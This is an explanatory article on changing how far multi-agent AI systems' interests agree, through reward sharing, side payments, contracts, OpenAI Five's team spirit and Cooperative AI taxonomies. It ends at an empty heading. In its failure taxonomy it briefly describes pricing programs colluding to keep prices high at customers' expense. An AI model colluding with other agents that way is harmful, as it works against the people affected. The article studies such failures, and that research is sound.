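# Changing how far AI agents' interests agree: reward sharing, contracts, payments, training and delegation

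## What it means for AI agents' interests to agree or conflict

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Trading programs, self-driving cars and teams of language models often act in settings with other agents, where each agent's success depends partly on what the others do. Agents' interests agree to the extent that the same outcomes are good for all of them, and conflict to the extent that one agent gains what another loses. Studies of multi-agent AI commonly classify situations by how far the agents' interests agree or conflict. People can change this, because whoever trains, pays or instructs the agents helps decide which outcomes are good for each.

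For example, *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) compared two ways of crediting a pair of simulated cooks in Forced Coordination, a kitchen task they have to complete together. The cooks learned the task by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In one scheme, both cooks earned credit for a useful step, whichever of them took it. In the other, only the cook that took the step earned credit. The task was the same in both. With a reward that people had written by hand, crediting only the acting cook cut the average score by about 65 points, to 0.4. With a reward that a language model had helped to design, it cut the score by about 68 points, also to 0.4. Each average covers only five training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain (somewhere between 41 and 92 points for the hand-written reward), but the score certainly fell.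 The drop depends on each cook learning from its own reward, because the two schemes are equivalent under a method that trains both cooks on one team total.

### The example dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, provides terms for describing such cases. A game has a set of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. In reinforcement learning, it is the agent's reward.

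The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), who study how agents can escape such dilemmas by sharing rewards, build one from two rules: an agent that cooperates gives the other agent 3, and an agent that defects gives itself 1. For example, two research agents at different firms might each hold data that the other could use. If an agent prepares its data for the other, the other gains 3. If it spends the time on its own work instead, it gains 1 itself. Each cell below lists the first agent's payoff first.

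| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The same holds for the second agent, so both defect and get 1 each. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

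Yet both agents would prefer the top left cell. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, but neither agent can bring it about alone. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent does better by defecting, though all prefer that everyone cooperates. Willis and colleagues also require that each switch to cooperation raise the group's total. Here, the agent that switches loses 1 and the other gains 3, so the total rises from 2 to 4 with the first switch and to 6 with the second.

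They also count a dilemma as resolved only if an outcome with the highest total payoff becomes dominant for every agent. Other researchers require only that it be an equilibrium, which is easier to achieve, but the agents may then end up in a different, worse equilibrium.

### From common interest to conflicting interest

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) argued that game theorists had focused too much on games like chess, where one side's win is the other's loss. He treated pure conflict as one extreme and games in which the players win or lose together as the other. His illustration uses Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. He gives three versions of the game, which differ only in the prizes. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations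 and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, they are opponents. If both win by choosing the same station, they are partners. If both win by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another, they are partly opponents and partly partners.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, divide the same spectrum into three:

- **Common interest:** whatever is better for one agent is better for the others.
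- **Mixed motives:** the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.
- **Conflicting interest:** one agent's gain is always another's loss.

The example dilemma is a mixed-motive game. Both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but if only one defects, each wants to be that one.

Most situations involve both common and conflicting interests. The Nobel Prize committee (2005) credited Schelling with stressing that this is true of almost all decisions involving several people. Strictly conflicting interests are nearly confined to pairs of agents. With three or more, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, it is mathematically impossible for every agent's payoffs to be completely opposed to every other agent's, and two agents can usually gain by joining forces against another.

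Schelling noted in a footnote that side payments turn games of pure common interest or pure conflict into mixed ones. A side payment is a transfer of payoff from one agent to another that depends on what they do. If an agent in a common-interest game can threaten to spoil the result unless its partner pays, the two now have a conflict. In a game of pure conflict, an agent that can offer its opponent compensation for giving way creates something to bargain over. Where two agents sit on the spectrum therefore depends on which payments they can make, as well as on their task.

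### Measuring agreement

Zizzo (2000), in *Game Harmony*, proposed measuring how far two players' interests agree by the correlation between their payoffs across all the outcomes of the game. The correlation is 1 when the payoffs rise and fall in exact proportion and −1 when they always add up to the same sum. Theorists also use it as a parameter they can vary. In *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games*, it runs from −1, where one player's gain is the other's loss, through 0, where the payoffs are unrelated, to 1, where they are identical.

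In the example dilemma, each agent's average payoff over the four cells is 2. From mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the first agent's payoffs differ from that average by 1, −2, 2 and −1, and the second agent's by 1, 2, −2 and −1. The products of the paired differences add up to −6. The squared differences add up to 10 for each agent, and −6 divided by 10 is −0.6.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that any two-player game is the sum of a shared part, in which both players get the same payoff, and an opposed part, in which one gains what the other loses. In the example dilemma, the shared part is 3 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 1 when both do. The opposed part is zero unless one agent defects alone, when it moves 2 from the cooperator to the defector. The correlation between the agents' payoffs is negative because the opposed part varies more than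 the shared part, even though the agents would both prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium.

In *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, Zizzo (2004) proved that the correlation between two players' payoffs rises when a positive fraction of the other player's payoff is added to each player's own. Suppose both agents in the example dilemma count the other's payoff at half weight. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5 to each and mutual defection 1.5, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 2. Cooperating is now the dominant action (4.5 beats 4, and 2 beats 1.5), and the correlation rises to about 0.38. The agents still have mixed motives, since each would rather be the lone defector than the lone cooperator. So changing agents' interests can be enough to make them cooperate well before those interests fully agree. In this game, any weight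 above one third is enough, because an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

The measure predicts people's behaviour to some extent. *Game harmony* (Zizzo and Tan, 2011) tested measures of this kind on players of well-known and randomly generated games. Zizzo summarises earlier experiments by the same pair, in which the correlation between a game's harmony and how often people cooperated in it ranged from 0.56 to 0.96, depending on the games and on what counted as cooperating.

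But the correlation has serious weaknesses. It gives every outcome equal weight, however unlikely. For example, if an agent can either work, which earns it and a bystander 3 each, or idle, which earns both nothing, the correlation is 1. Adding a third option, in which the agent loses 10 and the bystander gains 10, lowers the correlation to about −0.87, even though the agent will never choose that option.

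The correlation also doesn't show what each agent controls. Take a game in which each agent gets 3 if it presses its own button, and another in which each gets 3 if the *other* agent presses. The four possible pairs of payoffs are the same in both games, and the correlation is zero in both. But in the first game the agents have no reason to negotiate, because each controls its own payoff, while in the second each agent's payoff depends entirely on what the other does.

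Counting only the likely outcomes would also cause a problem. In the example dilemma, the likely outcome is mutual defection, where the agents get 1 each, and a measure based on that outcome alone would show no conflict, as Zizzo noted. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, have another reason to count every outcome. Which outcomes occur depends on how capable the agents are, and they want to measure agreement separately from capability. Counting every outcome seems right here, provided the correlation is taken as a description of the payoffs and not as a forecast of behaviour.

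### Four things "interests" can mean

So far we have taken the payoffs in the table as given. With AI agents, it matters whose payoffs they are and where they come from, and "interests" can refer to any of four things.

*Task payoffs* are what agents receive from the environment, such as points in a simulation or profit in a market. *Payoffs after transfers* are what each agent has after side payments and reward sharing. *The agent's objective* is the goal its developer trained it to pursue or its user gave it. *The principal's interests* are those of the person, firm or developer the agent acts for.

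Sourbut and colleagues give an example in which an agent's objective differs from its principal's interests. Two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion takes 3 off for each car if both are on the autobahn and 2 off if both are on the beachfront. The autobahn is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. Their objectives conflict because each car does best with the autobahn to itself. But if one passenger actually prefers the scenery, both passengers would be happiest with one car on each road. The passengers' interests then agree, and the cars conflict only because one of them has the wrong objective.

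An agent's objective can also drift away from the task payoffs. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language models reasoned about other agents' payoffs as well as their own. It modelled each agent as maximising an objective that combines its own payoff, the others' payoffs and a penalty for straying far from what the others do. The weights on these terms shift from round to round. The fitted model is based on behaviour and written reasoning, so it is weaker evidence of the agents' objectives than a known training reward would be. Still, it suggests that an experimenter's payoff table may not describe what the agents are trying to maximise.

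The levers for changing interests act on different items in this list:

| Lever | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Sharing reward among agents in training | The agent's objective |
| Binding contracts, including those that language models write | Payoffs after transfers |
| Payments that one agent or an outsider promises | Payoffs after transfers |
| A common goal for language models | The agent's objective |
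| A common origin for language models | None of the four directly; perhaps the agent's objective, perhaps only its beliefs |
| A principal's choice of what its agent should want | The agent's objective |
| Rules and penalties for pricing agents | Task payoffs |
| Opposed rewards in AI debate | The agent's objective |

Research often conflates transfers with objectives. For example, the survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a single symbol for "the designed reward or transfer mechanism". The difference matters when agents have different owners. A transfer only moves existing payoff between agents, and self-interested agents may agree to it because each ends up better off. Extra reward for being helpful does not come from existing payoff. As Willis and colleagues argue, it may not be rational for an independent agent to adopt such a reward, whereas a developer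 that trains both agents can add it to their objectives.

No lever in the table changes what the principals want. A transfer affects the principals if the agents' payoffs are the principals' money. If the payoffs are only a training signal, the principals' interests do not change.

### Changing beliefs, communication or skill instead

Agents can also start cooperating without any change in their interests. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate when experimenters tell them that the other player is similar to them. The message leaves the payoffs the same, but it may change the model's estimate of what the other player will do. An agent that thinks the other will match its choice with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from cooperating in the example dilemma and 4 − 3*p* from defecting, so cooperating looks better once *p* exceeds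 two thirds. (Standard game theory rejects this reasoning because one's own choice does not cause the other's.) If cooperating raised the other agent's payoff by 6 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to about 0.58. In the experiments, too, the models switched to cooperation at lower levels of similarity when it brought larger benefits. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor made no real difference.

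Agents can also fail to cooperate when they have no reason not to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), language-model agents hold information that others need, and they lose nothing by sending it and gain nothing by withholding it. Since they have no incentive to defect, a group that does badly must be unwilling or incompetent. A bonus for sharing would change the agents' payoffs, but a protocol specifying who sends what to whom might help just as much without changing them. Even agents with the same interests can fail to coordinate if they guess wrongly what the others will do, and they then need a way to communicate.

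Sourbut and colleagues tested how much each factor matters by generating random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals did better as the agents' objectives came closer to their own, as the principals' and agents' interests agreed more across the group, and as the agents grew more capable, both alone and together. Agreement mattered more than capability, though the researchers attribute this partly to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

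Commitment is partly a capability and partly a way of changing agents' interests. Dafoe and colleagues list it with understanding and communication among the capabilities that agents need in order to cooperate, and being able to make a binding promise is a kind of skill. But a contract that fines defectors also changes the payoff from defecting. In the example dilemma, an enforced fine of 2 would lower a defector's payoffs from 4 to 2 and from 1 to −1, and both agents would cooperate without having learned anything new about each other.

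## How two Cooperative AI reports classify agents' interests

The field of Cooperative AI studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, in a report that divides situations into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Three researchers worked on both reports, and both reports classify situations by what the agents want. But someone has usually chosen what an AI agent wants, and classifying situations by those wants can hide that choice.

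### A spectrum meant to redirect research

Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI researchers worked too much on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. They checked this by counting citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to roughly identify what each cited paper studied. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

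But games of pure conflict are rare. If two players have two actions each, and we look only at how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games. In the vast majority of them, the players have some common interest. The researchers therefore expected to gain more from studying games in which cooperation is possible.

The classification doesn't depend on where the payoffs come from. The example dilemma has mixed motives whether its payoffs come from a market or from a reward function written by a developer.

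### What "as given" means

When they set out the scope of the field, Dafoe and colleagues write that Cooperative AI "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given". This contrasts the field with AI alignment, which tries to make a machine's preferences match what its principal intends, so it does not mean that Cooperative AI ignores every way of changing agents' interests.

They call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the principal's wishes take priority over the machine's. If alignment succeeds, the principal and the machine have pure common interest. Cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" problems, in which there are several principals and all their preferences count. For example, alignment would make each self-driving car want what its passenger wants. Cooperative AI would then help the cars deal with each other when their passengers want different things.

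Holding the passengers' preferences fixed makes sense because the field aims to improve joint welfare, which requires some standard for whether people are better off. If researchers could also change what people want, they could call any outcome a success after persuading everyone to like it.

The word "fundamental" also allows for changing payoffs without changing anyone's underlying preferences, and much of the report covers ways to do this. A commitment device can penalize breaking a promise or remove the option of breaking it. An institution can repeat a game, link it to other games or add outside incentives that change its payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that "changing the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

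The report also notes, as Schelling did, that opponents may gain a common interest if one can help the other at some loss to itself. For example, if an action lowers one agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 6, the second agent can compensate the first and still be better off. So the report doesn't treat a game's place on the spectrum as permanent.

It is less useful to a developer who is choosing rewards for several machines at once. The two simulated cooks described earlier, for example, can earn credit together or separately. This isn't a horizontal problem, because there is only one principal, and it isn't quite the usual vertical problem either. If both cooks wanted exactly what the developer wants, they would share a goal, and the developer would not have to choose between joint and separate rewards. But a training reward usually only approximates what the developer wants, and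 there can be a reason to reward each cook separately. Hammond and colleagues point out that when several agents learn at once, it can be unclear whose actions caused a good or bad result. Separate rewards can make that clearer, but they also give the cooks different interests. A field that starts with the agents' preferences addresses only what happens after the developer has made this trade-off.

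### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents' objectives are the same, overlapping or completely opposed, and by whether we want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' objectives | Do we want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly | Yes | Two driving models follow different rules and block an emergency vehicle |
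| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Yes | Agents that share a lake take too many fish |
| Collusion | Usually overlapping, sometimes the same | No | Pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense |

They leave out cases where we want cooperation but the agents' objectives are completely opposed, because one agent can then gain only if another loses.

They define "the same" strictly. Two members of a team that wins or loses together have the same objective, but two agents that each want to win a single prize have only symmetrical objectives. They use "conflict" more broadly than in everyday speech, to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that leaves room for a Pareto improvement, such as mutual defection in the example dilemma.

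The report's own driving experiment illustrates miscoordination. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. After this training, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without it. Both models were trying to let the vehicle through, so they needed a common rule rather than a stronger incentive to do so.

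The fishing example comes from GovSim, a test in which language models manage a shared lake, a shared pasture or industrial pollution. Researchers tried 15 models, and even the most advanced prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Each agent can gain by taking more than its share, so the problem remains even if agents know what the others plan to do.

### The case against sorting by objectives

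When the simulated cooks keep getting in each other's way, the failure counts as miscoordination if they are rewarded together and as conflict if they are rewarded separately. The kitchen and the task are the same in both cases, so the developer determines the category by choosing the reward. The label describes only the relation between the cooks, and a developer who takes it as a fact about the task may never think of changing the reward.

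The label can also narrow the search for solutions. For miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues recommend research on communication, norms and conventions, and agents' ability to model one another. This research can help agents that already share a goal, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether they should share one.

Asking whether "we" want cooperation raises a similar difficulty, because it is unclear who "we" are. Firms may be happy when their pricing programs collude, while their customers are not. The classification therefore already depends on someone's wishes, but it doesn't specify whose they are or whether that person can change the agents' incentives.

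### What the reports say about changing objectives

Hammond and colleagues also discuss where objectives come from, and their discussion implies that a designer can create common interest. They observe that two people rarely want exactly the same thing. Even teammates who both want to win may each want to score the winning point. Designers can more easily give AI agents exactly the same goal, most likely when a single principal deploys several agents on one task. The principal may do this because parts of the task must happen at the same time in different places, because the whole task would be too complex for one agent, or to guard against one agent failing.

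Several of their remedies for conflict also change agents' interests. Agents could learn to pay each other for cooperating, or a designer could pay them. Another remedy is to give agents what the researchers call cooperative dispositions. In simulations, reinforcement-learning agents have cooperated more when they cared more about future rewards, disliked unequal outcomes or were penalized for inefficiency. For language models, the researchers suggest changing the training data or process to reduce traits such as vengefulness or a tendency to see every interaction as pure conflict. On collusion, they cite a framework in which a designer can change the agents' rewards as well as what the agents can do or observe.

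They also discuss how training and selection can create conflict. If developers keep the agents that do best relative to the others, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, even if the task itself would have let them all do well. The reports leave open whether agents trained this way are more prone to conflict.

An experiment they describe gives some reason to think that developers' choices matter. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of language models play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. The models had similar capabilities and played the same game, so the differences probably came from how their developers had made them. But the experiment can't show which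 choices were responsible, and it was run only five times with each model.

Dafoe and colleagues come closer to including the person who can intervene, because they also sort cooperation problems by perspective. A researcher can take the perspective of an individual trying to do well among others, or of a planner trying to improve results for the whole group. The planner can change the game through policies, institutions and central mechanisms that individuals don't control. This distinction is separate from the spectrum, so a reader can't tell from "mixed motives" alone whether a planner exists.

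### The case for sorting by objectives

A classification describes the agents' interests at one time, and it can be useful without explaining how the situation arose. If someone changes those interests, the situation moves to another category, so calling the cooks' problem a conflict doesn't mean it must remain one.

The category also helps people choose a remedy. If agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. This can fail when interests differ. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver may announce that they will drive straight, but the other can pretend not to hear. A binding commitment could still work in that case.

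The type of problem also affects what to expect as AI improves. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can be better at pursuing objectives that clash with the result we want. Someone deciding whether to wait for better models or change the incentives now would need to know which problem they have, and they could not learn that from the history of the agents' objectives.

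The defence is strongest when nobody controls all the agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help if the agents act freely and self-interested private actors build them independently. A firm can make its own negotiating agent more generous, but it has to take the objective of a competitor's agent as given, and the competitor may exploit the change.

*Mixed Motive Settings*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum for newcomers, responds to a related objection that AI agents could be designed to be friendly and altruistic, since no law of nature makes them behave like self-interested people. The foundation agrees that there is no such law but replies that developers have clear financial incentives to make agents that are also strategic and hard to exploit. This reply concerns what developers will want to do and doesn't show that they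 can't do otherwise. Rules or payments could also change their incentives.

Agents also shouldn't always agree. If a buyer and a seller want different prices, an agent that adopted the seller's objective would fail the buyer. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that serve their users well to compete and cooperate much as people do. They also stress that aligning each agent with its own principal isn't enough to prevent disasters, since capable agents with very similar objectives can still produce terrible results together. On this view, the main task is to help agents with different goals find outcomes that suit all their principals, so it makes sense to start with the goals as they are.

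This part of the defence depends on the agents having several principals. It is much weaker when one company owns every robot in a warehouse, or one laboratory writes every reward in a simulation. The three categories don't distinguish these cases from a market of rival firms, although the warehouse owner can change every robot's objective and no single firm can change the objectives of all the agents in the market.

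### Later taxonomies

Some later work keeps the categories and says little more about who chose the objectives. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a law paper, reuses the idea that failures depend on a system's intended behaviour and on the objectives "assigned to individual agents". The word "assigned" implies that someone set the objectives, but the paper still sorts failures by how the agents' objectives relate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes coordination failures from conflict, and notes that agents may pursue shared or individual goals. In its example, a lead agent splits a literature review into parts and gives each to a specialised agent. The lead agent therefore sets some of the goals, which a distinction between shared and individual goals doesn't capture.

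*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 40 tests of agents' behaviour, has a similar gap. It lists collusion, cascading failures, information leaks and poor coordination among the risks of multi-agent systems. It compares the tests along six dimensions, including the source of adversarial pressure, the realism of the environment and the scoring method. None covers who set the agents' incentives, so the taxonomy might not distinguish a test in which one developer rewards all the agents from one in which each agent has a different owner.

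Two reports for the Australian government focus more on who controls the agents. One of them, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), covers only systems in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured. It still lists "mixed motive dynamics" among six main ways such systems fail, because agents that each pursue a sensible objective can produce a poor result overall. The organisation could, in principle, change the objectives, but the report only identifies and analyses risks and leaves the choice of how to treat them to others.

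A year later, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, made control the basis of their classification. They distinguish three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent, and specifies each agent's objectives and permissions.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations govern their own agents under shared rules.
- **Open environments:** agents meet with no central authority, and any shared standards are voluntary.

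The report also identifies who can act on each risk it examines. In the first tier, this is always the organisation that deploys the agents. In the second, it may also be whoever runs the shared framework, and in the third, some measures require collective action. Of these later taxonomies, this one comes closest to including who could change the agents' incentives.

The tiers classify agents by who governs them, which doesn't show whether the agents' interests agree. The 2026 report introduces misaligned incentives as a source of new failures only in the federated tier. Under singular governance, it covers miscoordination and the spread of errors, and its ten main risk factors include vague messages between agents and models that share the same blind spots. Rewards that set one agent against another are not among them, although the researchers say their list is selective. A company that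 scores each of its sales agents on that agent's own sales could therefore create a conflict that the report doesn't mention under singular governance, where the company has the most power to fix it.

Control can also change while a system is running. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think it governs every agent in its customer service system until a customer sends their own AI agent. The company can still change its own agents' objectives, but it now has to deal with an agent whose objective someone else chose.

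## Sharing reward among agents trained together

A developer who trains several agents together writes each agent's reward function. The developer can therefore decide how much each agent gains when the others do well, and doesn't need anyone's consent.

### Pong with a different prize for scoring

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of agents to play Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth and one scores when the other misses. Each agent learned separately from the images on the screen. The player that missed always received a reward of −1. The researchers varied the scoring player's reward from 1, as in the ordinary game, to −1, which penalized both players equally whenever either missed.

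When scoring earned a reward of 1, the agents competed. They often hit the ball at sharp angles, so that it bounced off the walls, and they served quickly after each point. When scoring earned −1 instead, they learned to pass the ball horizontally. In every game, both agents eventually moved to the top edge of the screen and kept the ball going between them. The researchers made the agents take occasional random actions, and at the edge these could move a paddle in only one direction. The agents also avoided serving, because they could only lose points in a new rally. Play then resumed only when a random action launched the ball, which took about 400 time steps on average.

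The agents' behaviour didn't change smoothly with the reward. They stopped serving on purpose as soon as scoring was worth 0 or less, but rallies became much longer only at −0.75, and some games at that setting never became cooperative. When scoring is worth between 0 and −1, both players would do best to keep the ball in play forever. But if a miss is likely soon anyway, each would rather score and lose, say, 0.5 than miss and lose 1. Tampuu and colleagues point out that competing can therefore be the best strategy for agents not skilled enough to sustain a rally.

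This experiment changed the total reward as well as how the agents divided it. In ordinary Pong, the two players' rewards add up to zero, so sharing them equally would give both zero after every point and leave them nothing to learn from. The researchers got cooperation by adding a penalty that both players could avoid.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI shared reward more literally when it trained OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A copy of the same neural network controlled each hero on OpenAI's team. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public.

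Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rewards. Every hero on the team got 5 for winning the game and between 2.25 and 6 for destroying an enemy tower, shrine or barracks. Other rewards went only to the hero concerned, such as those for collecting gold, gaining experience or staying healthy. A setting between 0 and 1, which the developers called team spirit, then determined how much the heroes shared:

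> hero's final reward = (1 − team spirit) × its own reward + team spirit × the team's average reward

At 0, each hero keeps its own reward. At 1, all five get the same.

The developers ultimately wanted the heroes to maximise the team's success, which corresponds to a setting of 1, but they started at 0.3 and raised it gradually over the ten months of training. A hero that gets reward for a teammate's good move has more trouble working out which of its own moves were good, and this matters most while it is still learning to fight. In smaller experiments, a setting of 0 gave the fastest progress at the start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The developers expected 1 to be best late in training, but these experiments ended far below the final system's skill, too early to test this. The developers later trained a second system from scratch, and it matched the original's skill at a setting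 of 0.8, before the planned increase to 1.

An early version seemed to play as a team, although its heroes' networks had no explicit way to communicate. The commentator Blitz, who played against it, said it felt like "five selfless players" (OpenAI, 2018). This version gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which usually come last when human teams divide resources. This fits with shared reward, but it could also have been a good way to win.

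Besides giving heroes on the same team a common interest, the developers made the two teams pure opponents. They subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the rewards of all ten heroes added up to zero. Without this step, both teams might have found ways to collect reward, for example by gathering gold without fighting.

### How much agents have to share

OpenAI chose its settings by trial and error. For simple games, Willis and colleagues calculate how much sharing is enough. Each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its own payoff, its retained share, and divides the rest equally among the others. With *n* agents, each ends up with:

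> *s* × its own payoff + (1 − *s*) / (*n* − 1) × the sum of the others' payoffs

Team spirit is the same scheme on a different scale. Since the team average includes the hero's own reward, a hero on a team of five keeps 76% of its reward at a team spirit of 0.3, 36% at 0.8 and 20% at 1.

In the example dilemma, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3, whatever the other agent does. It keeps a share *s* of its own payoff and receives 1 − *s* of the other's, so by switching it loses *s* and gains 3(1 − *s*). Cooperation is therefore the dominant action when 3(1 − *s*) is greater than *s*, which is true whenever *s* is below 3/4. This threshold is the game's self-interest level, *s*\*. At exactly 3/4 the agents are indifferent, so each has to give away slightly more than a quarter of its payoff.

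| Retained share | Both cooperate | One cooperates (cooperator, defector) | Both defect | Correlation between payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | −0.6 |
| 3/4 | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Sharing doesn't change the total payoff of any outcome. When both agents act the same way, their transfers cancel out and each keeps its original payoff. When only one defects, sharing moves payoff from the defector to the cooperator. If the scheme works, both agents cooperate, so neither gives up any reward on balance.

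The correlation between the agents' payoffs rises from −0.6 to 1 as they share more. At a retained share of 3/4, each agent gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, whatever it does itself. The correlation is then zero because each agent's payoff depends only on the other's choice. At 1/2, both agents get the same payoff in every outcome, so they have a pure common interest. In this game, cooperation becomes dominant as soon as the correlation is positive.

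Other games need a much higher correlation. In a Stag Hunt, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other agent cooperates too. In Willis and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and if only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. The self-interest level is 2/3, where the correlation is about 0.83. Their version of Chicken has the same self-interest level and correlation. A developer therefore can't use the correlation to tell how much sharing a game needs.

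Agents in larger groups usually have to share more. Suppose an agent that cooperates still lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the others' payoffs by 3 in total, but the group is larger. Each agent now receives only a small part of every other agent's payoff, so it gains less from helping. The self-interest level is 3/(*n* + 2), which is 1/4 for ten agents and about 3% for a hundred. But some amount of sharing is always enough in a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it. If every agent keeps 1/*n* of its payoff and shares the rest equally, each gets the group's average payoff, which cooperation raises by definition.

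### Choosing whom to share with

Agents can often keep more of their payoffs if they share only with those who affect them. Willis and colleagues show this with two versions of the example dilemma, each with three agents. In both, a defecting agent gives itself 1. In the symmetrical version, a cooperating agent gives 1.5 to each of the other two. In the cyclical version, a cooperating agent gives 3 to the next agent in a ring, so agent 1 helps agent 2, 2 helps 3, and 3 helps 1.

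If the agents share equally, the self-interest level is 3/5 in both versions. An agent that cooperates loses *s* and raises the others' combined payoff by 3. It receives (1 − *s*)/2 of that increase, so its gain equals its loss when *s* is 3/5.

In the ring, half of this sharing is wasted. Agent 1 can help only agent 2, so a stake in agent 3's payoff gives it no reason to cooperate. Each agent can do better by giving a quarter of its payoff to the agent that helps it and nothing to the other. Cooperating then costs an agent 3/4 and earns it a quarter of 3, which is also 3/4. Willis and colleagues write such a scheme as a transfer matrix, in which each row shows how one agent divides its payoff:

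| | Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives | Agent 3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's payoff** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Agent 2's payoff** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| **Agent 3's payoff** | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Schemes are compared by the fraction of its own payoff kept by the agent that keeps the least. The general self-interest level is the highest value this fraction can take while cooperation is still dominant for everyone. It is 3/4 for the cyclical version. In the symmetrical version it remains 3/5, because every agent depends on both of the others and has to reward them both.

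As the number of agents grows, the ring's general level stays at 3/4, whereas the symmetrical game's level falls towards zero. Willis and colleagues also consider a circle in which every agent affects every other, but the effect halves with each step of distance. The level then never falls below 3/7, and at that level the agents only have to share with their immediate neighbours. A firm with a hundred warehouse robots that mostly got in the way of the robots next to them could therefore leave each robot with a large stake in its own work.

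Unequal sharing can also give agents different roles. In one three-agent game, the total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. Equal sharing treats all three alike, so it can't determine which one should defect. If the agents agree on this in advance, a suitable sharing matrix makes following the plan each agent's dominant action, but the least self-interested agents can then keep only 3/11 of their own payoffs.

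A computer can find the best matrix by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, but only for small groups. Each additional agent roughly tripled the computing time, which reached 86 seconds for 17 agents on a laptop. For 30 agents, the payoff table alone would contain about 30 billion numbers. Agents can instead learn a matrix while they train, as with an algorithm called D3C. But D3C is also designed to keep the transfers small, and in its developers' experiments the agents earned less in total than fully cooperative ones would have.

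### Estimating the level by training agents

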